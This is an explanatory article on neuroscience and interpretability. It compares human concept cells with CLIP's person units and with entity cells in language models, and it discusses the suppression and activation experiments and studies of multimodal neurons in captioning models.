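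Researchers have traditionally described such neurons by category instead, and 121 of the 874 were selective for categories. But 82 of these responded to more than one category, and for 45 of those, the categories were in the same region of the map. When an image's appearance didn't match its category, the neurons responded to its appearance. For instance, a neuron that responded to chairs also responded to an indoor scene labeled "apple" in ImageNet.

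In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) criticise a related study of faces by the same group. Patients in that study saw each picture only once, and a response had to exceed the baseline by only two standard deviations to count, so many responses could be false positives. The responses also came more than 400 milliseconds after the picture appeared, which is late for visual recognition and fits memory better.

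Evidence that some neurons respond to concepts does not rule out others that respond to visual features, or vice versa. Visual similarity cannot explain why a neuron responds to both a photograph of Halle Berry and her written name. But a neuron that responds to several photographs of one person may be responding to features the photographs share. Researchers can check for this by also testing the person's name or a very different picture.

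### How CLIP's person units compare

| | Concept cells in the brain | Person units in CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Forms they respond to | Photographs and drawings; for some cells, written and spoken names | Photographs, drawings and printed names |
| Example of an association | Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow | Donald Trump and, more weakly, Mike Pence |
| Likely source of associations | One person's experiences | Internet captions |
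| Units per person | Perhaps millions | One for Trump in each model examined, none for most people |
| Pictures per unit | About 90 in a session | Millions |
| Experiments on single units | Recording | Recording, switching off or activating |

The associations look alike but may differ in how they form and whether they can change. Arruda and Quian Quiroga note that the Aniston neuron responded to Kudrow but not to the other members of the *Friends* cast. Another neuron responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren but not to Sylvester Stallone, although all three appeared in *Rocky* films. They take this as a sign that the links come from personal experience and not from a general category such as "Friends cast". They also describe experiments in which neurons began to respond to a new subject after the patient learned to pair it with the old one. In CLIP, the unit that responds to Aniston is one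 for *Friends* as a whole. CLIP's associations come from the captions of many people and stay fixed after training.

The brain's shared cells may help store such links. *When shared concept cells support associations* uses a lower estimate, in which 0.23% of the neurons respond to each concept. If each concept's neurons were chosen at random from a billion, each concept would have about 2.3 million neurons, and two unrelated concepts would share about 5,300. Larger overlaps could then indicate that two concepts are related, much as the Trump unit's response to Pence helps CLIP represent Pence.

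The table's figures for units per person are hard to compare because the brain estimate counts every neuron that responds above a threshold, while Goh and colleagues counted units by the subject that activates them most. One unit out of RN50x4's 2,560 is 0.04% of the layer, and the brain estimate of 0.54% would be about 14 units. A photograph of Trump may well activate 14 units strongly, including ones for politics or the United States. Counting every CLIP unit that responds above a threshold might therefore make CLIP's code look more like the brain's.

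Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus*, compared CLIP with the brain more directly, using fMRI scans of five people looking at 50 ImageNet pictures. These scans measure blood flow in small volumes of tissue called voxels. For each of the 1,225 possible pairs of pictures, they calculated how different the brain's two patterns of activity were, and did the same for a model's activations. A model fits the brain well if the pairs that produce very different activations in the model also produce very different patterns in the brain.

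As a group, models trained on images together with text or sound matched activity patterns in the hippocampus significantly better than models trained on only images or only text. The difference between CLIP's ResNet-50 and an ordinary ResNet-50 was not significant by itself. The hippocampal signal was weak. Across all voxels, the participants' patterns agreed with one another no better than chance, so Choksi and colleagues used only the 30 voxels that responded most strongly.

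The result is some evidence that multimodal training makes a model's overall representation more like the brain's, but almost no evidence about single units. A voxel contains a great many neurons, and neighbouring concept cells usually respond to unrelated things. The comparison also depends on whole patterns of activity. Choksi and colleagues measured the difference between two patterns as one minus their correlation. Cosine similarity is the same as correlation except that it doesn't first subtract each pattern's average, and if they had used it, rotating the model's units would not have changed the result.

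The main advantage of studying a network rather than a brain is that researchers can change a unit and run the same input again. Researchers have done this in language models, but nobody seems to have published such a test for CLIP's person units.

### Entity cells in language models

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched seven language models for neurons specific to one person, place or other named thing, which they call entity cells. They used 200 popular entities and examined the hidden units of the MLP layers, which have a privileged basis. For each entity, they recorded every neuron's activation at the end of the name in prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They expressed each activation in standard deviations from the neuron's average on 399 general prompts, and ranked the neurons by

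S = (mean activation)² / (standard deviation across prompts)

A neuron with activations of 9 and 11 has a mean of 10, a standard deviation of 1 and a score of 100. A neuron with activations of 2 and 18 has the same mean but a standard deviation of 8, so it scores only 12.5. The neuron with the highest score became the entity's candidate cell.

A neuron can get a high score by responding consistently to one name, even if it also responds to others. Even so, nearly all the entities had different candidate neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. San Francisco had its own candidate, although OpenAI's researchers found no unit for it in CLIP. For 99% of the entities, the candidate was in the first six of the model's 28 layers.

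Three pairs of entities did share a neuron: Japan and the Empire of Japan, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy and Helen of Troy. Both names in each pair end with the same word, and Yona and colleagues took their measurements at that word, so these neurons may respond to the word more than to the entity. Other tests suggest some neurons are less tied to spelling. One neuron ranked first for both "FBI" and its full name, another for Paris in several scripts, and another for most misspellings of Barack Obama. But each of these tests covered only one entity.

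To test whether the model uses these cells, Yona and colleagues multiplied a cell's activation by a negative number. Multiplying the Obama cell's activation by −3 reduced their measure of what the model could recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while the measure for Trump stayed at 0.996. Across all 200 entities, 131 cells passed their checks for a substantial loss of recall specific to the entity. This is good evidence that suppressing these cells can block recall selectively, but it probably overstates how much recall normally depends on them. A factor of −3 turns an activation of 10 into −30, so the cell adds the reverse of its usual output, which is a stronger intervention than switching it off.

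They also tested whether activating the Obama cell could supply a missing entity. In a question such as "Who is the spouse of X?", they replaced the model's activations at X with an average over many entities, then activated the cell. They counted an answer as correct if its first token (a word or part of a word) was among the model's five most likely next tokens. The main comparison used only the 109 questions that the model could answer when given the real name.

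| What they activated at X | Correct answers out of 109 |
|---|---|
| Average entity only | 1.8% |
| Average entity and another entity's cell | 1.8% |
| Average entity and the right cell | 63.3% |

A single neuron can therefore be enough to make the model retrieve facts about a person whom the prompt does not name. However, Yona and colleagues chose the best of nine strengths for each entity, which they acknowledge may make the result look better than a fixed strength would.

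The effects were much less reliable in models from other developers.

| Model | Cells that passed the suppression test, out of 200 | Of these, cells that passed the activation test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

The activation test in this table used up to five neurons per entity, although in Qwen2.5-7B one neuron worked almost as well. In OLMo, suppressing a neuron also impaired recall for the control entity. Further training of Qwen2.5-7B to follow instructions left the candidate neuron unchanged for 190 of the 200 entities, but the newer Qwen3-8B gave weaker results. Yona and colleagues suggest that training data might explain the differences. The checks for the suppression test also considered whether a neuron was in an early layer, which may have put models with deeper candidates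 at a disadvantage.

Even Qwen2.5-7B cannot have a neuron for every entity. Its first six layers have about 114,000 hidden units, far fewer than the number of people, places and works with Wikipedia articles. The 200 entities were all popular, as were most of the people for whom OpenAI found units in CLIP.

The entity cells also do not seem to contain the facts. Yona and colleagues think the cells give later layers access to facts stored across many units. Arruda and Quian Quiroga similarly describe concept cells as pointers to detailed memories distributed over the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Rey, Gori and colleagues, in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, argue that a full memory combines mostly invariant cells in the medial temporal lobe with sensory detail represented in the neocortex.

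Units selective for one person occur in very different systems, but in both the brain and language models they appear to work alongside a population code rather than replace it. CLIP's person units probably have a different role. Only the pooling layer separates the best-known ones from the output, so there are no later layers in which their activity could be used to retrieve further facts about the person.

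### Multimodal neurons in models that write about images

Researchers also use the term "multimodal neuron" for units in models that describe images or answer questions about them. These units are in the language-model part, not the image encoder.

Schwettmann and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, connected an image encoder trained without captions to a language model trained only on text. They kept both fixed and trained only a linear map between them. They searched the language model for neurons that contributed to a particular word in the caption, and found some that responded to a visual subject and promoted the word for it. Changing these neurons' activity changed the captions. Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers*, developed a way to find such neurons without calculating gradients,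 and used those neurons to edit what a model writes about an image.

Under this definition, a neuron in a captioning model can count as multimodal if it responds to photographs of horses and makes the word "horse" more likely, even if it would not respond to a picture of the printed word. A multimodal neuron in CLIP's image encoder, by contrast, must respond to photographs, drawings and pictures of written words, all of which reach it as pixels. Unit 244 in CLIP, for example, responds to the printed word "spider" but does not produce any words.

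The two kinds of neuron can therefore occur independently. In the model that Schwettmann and colleagues studied, the image encoder was trained without text, so the link between an image of a horse and the word "horse" had to form after the encoder. In CLIP, training on captions can create that link inside the image encoder. The 2025 experiments on neurons for cultures and for reading in newer generative models involved sets of neurons, not single ones.
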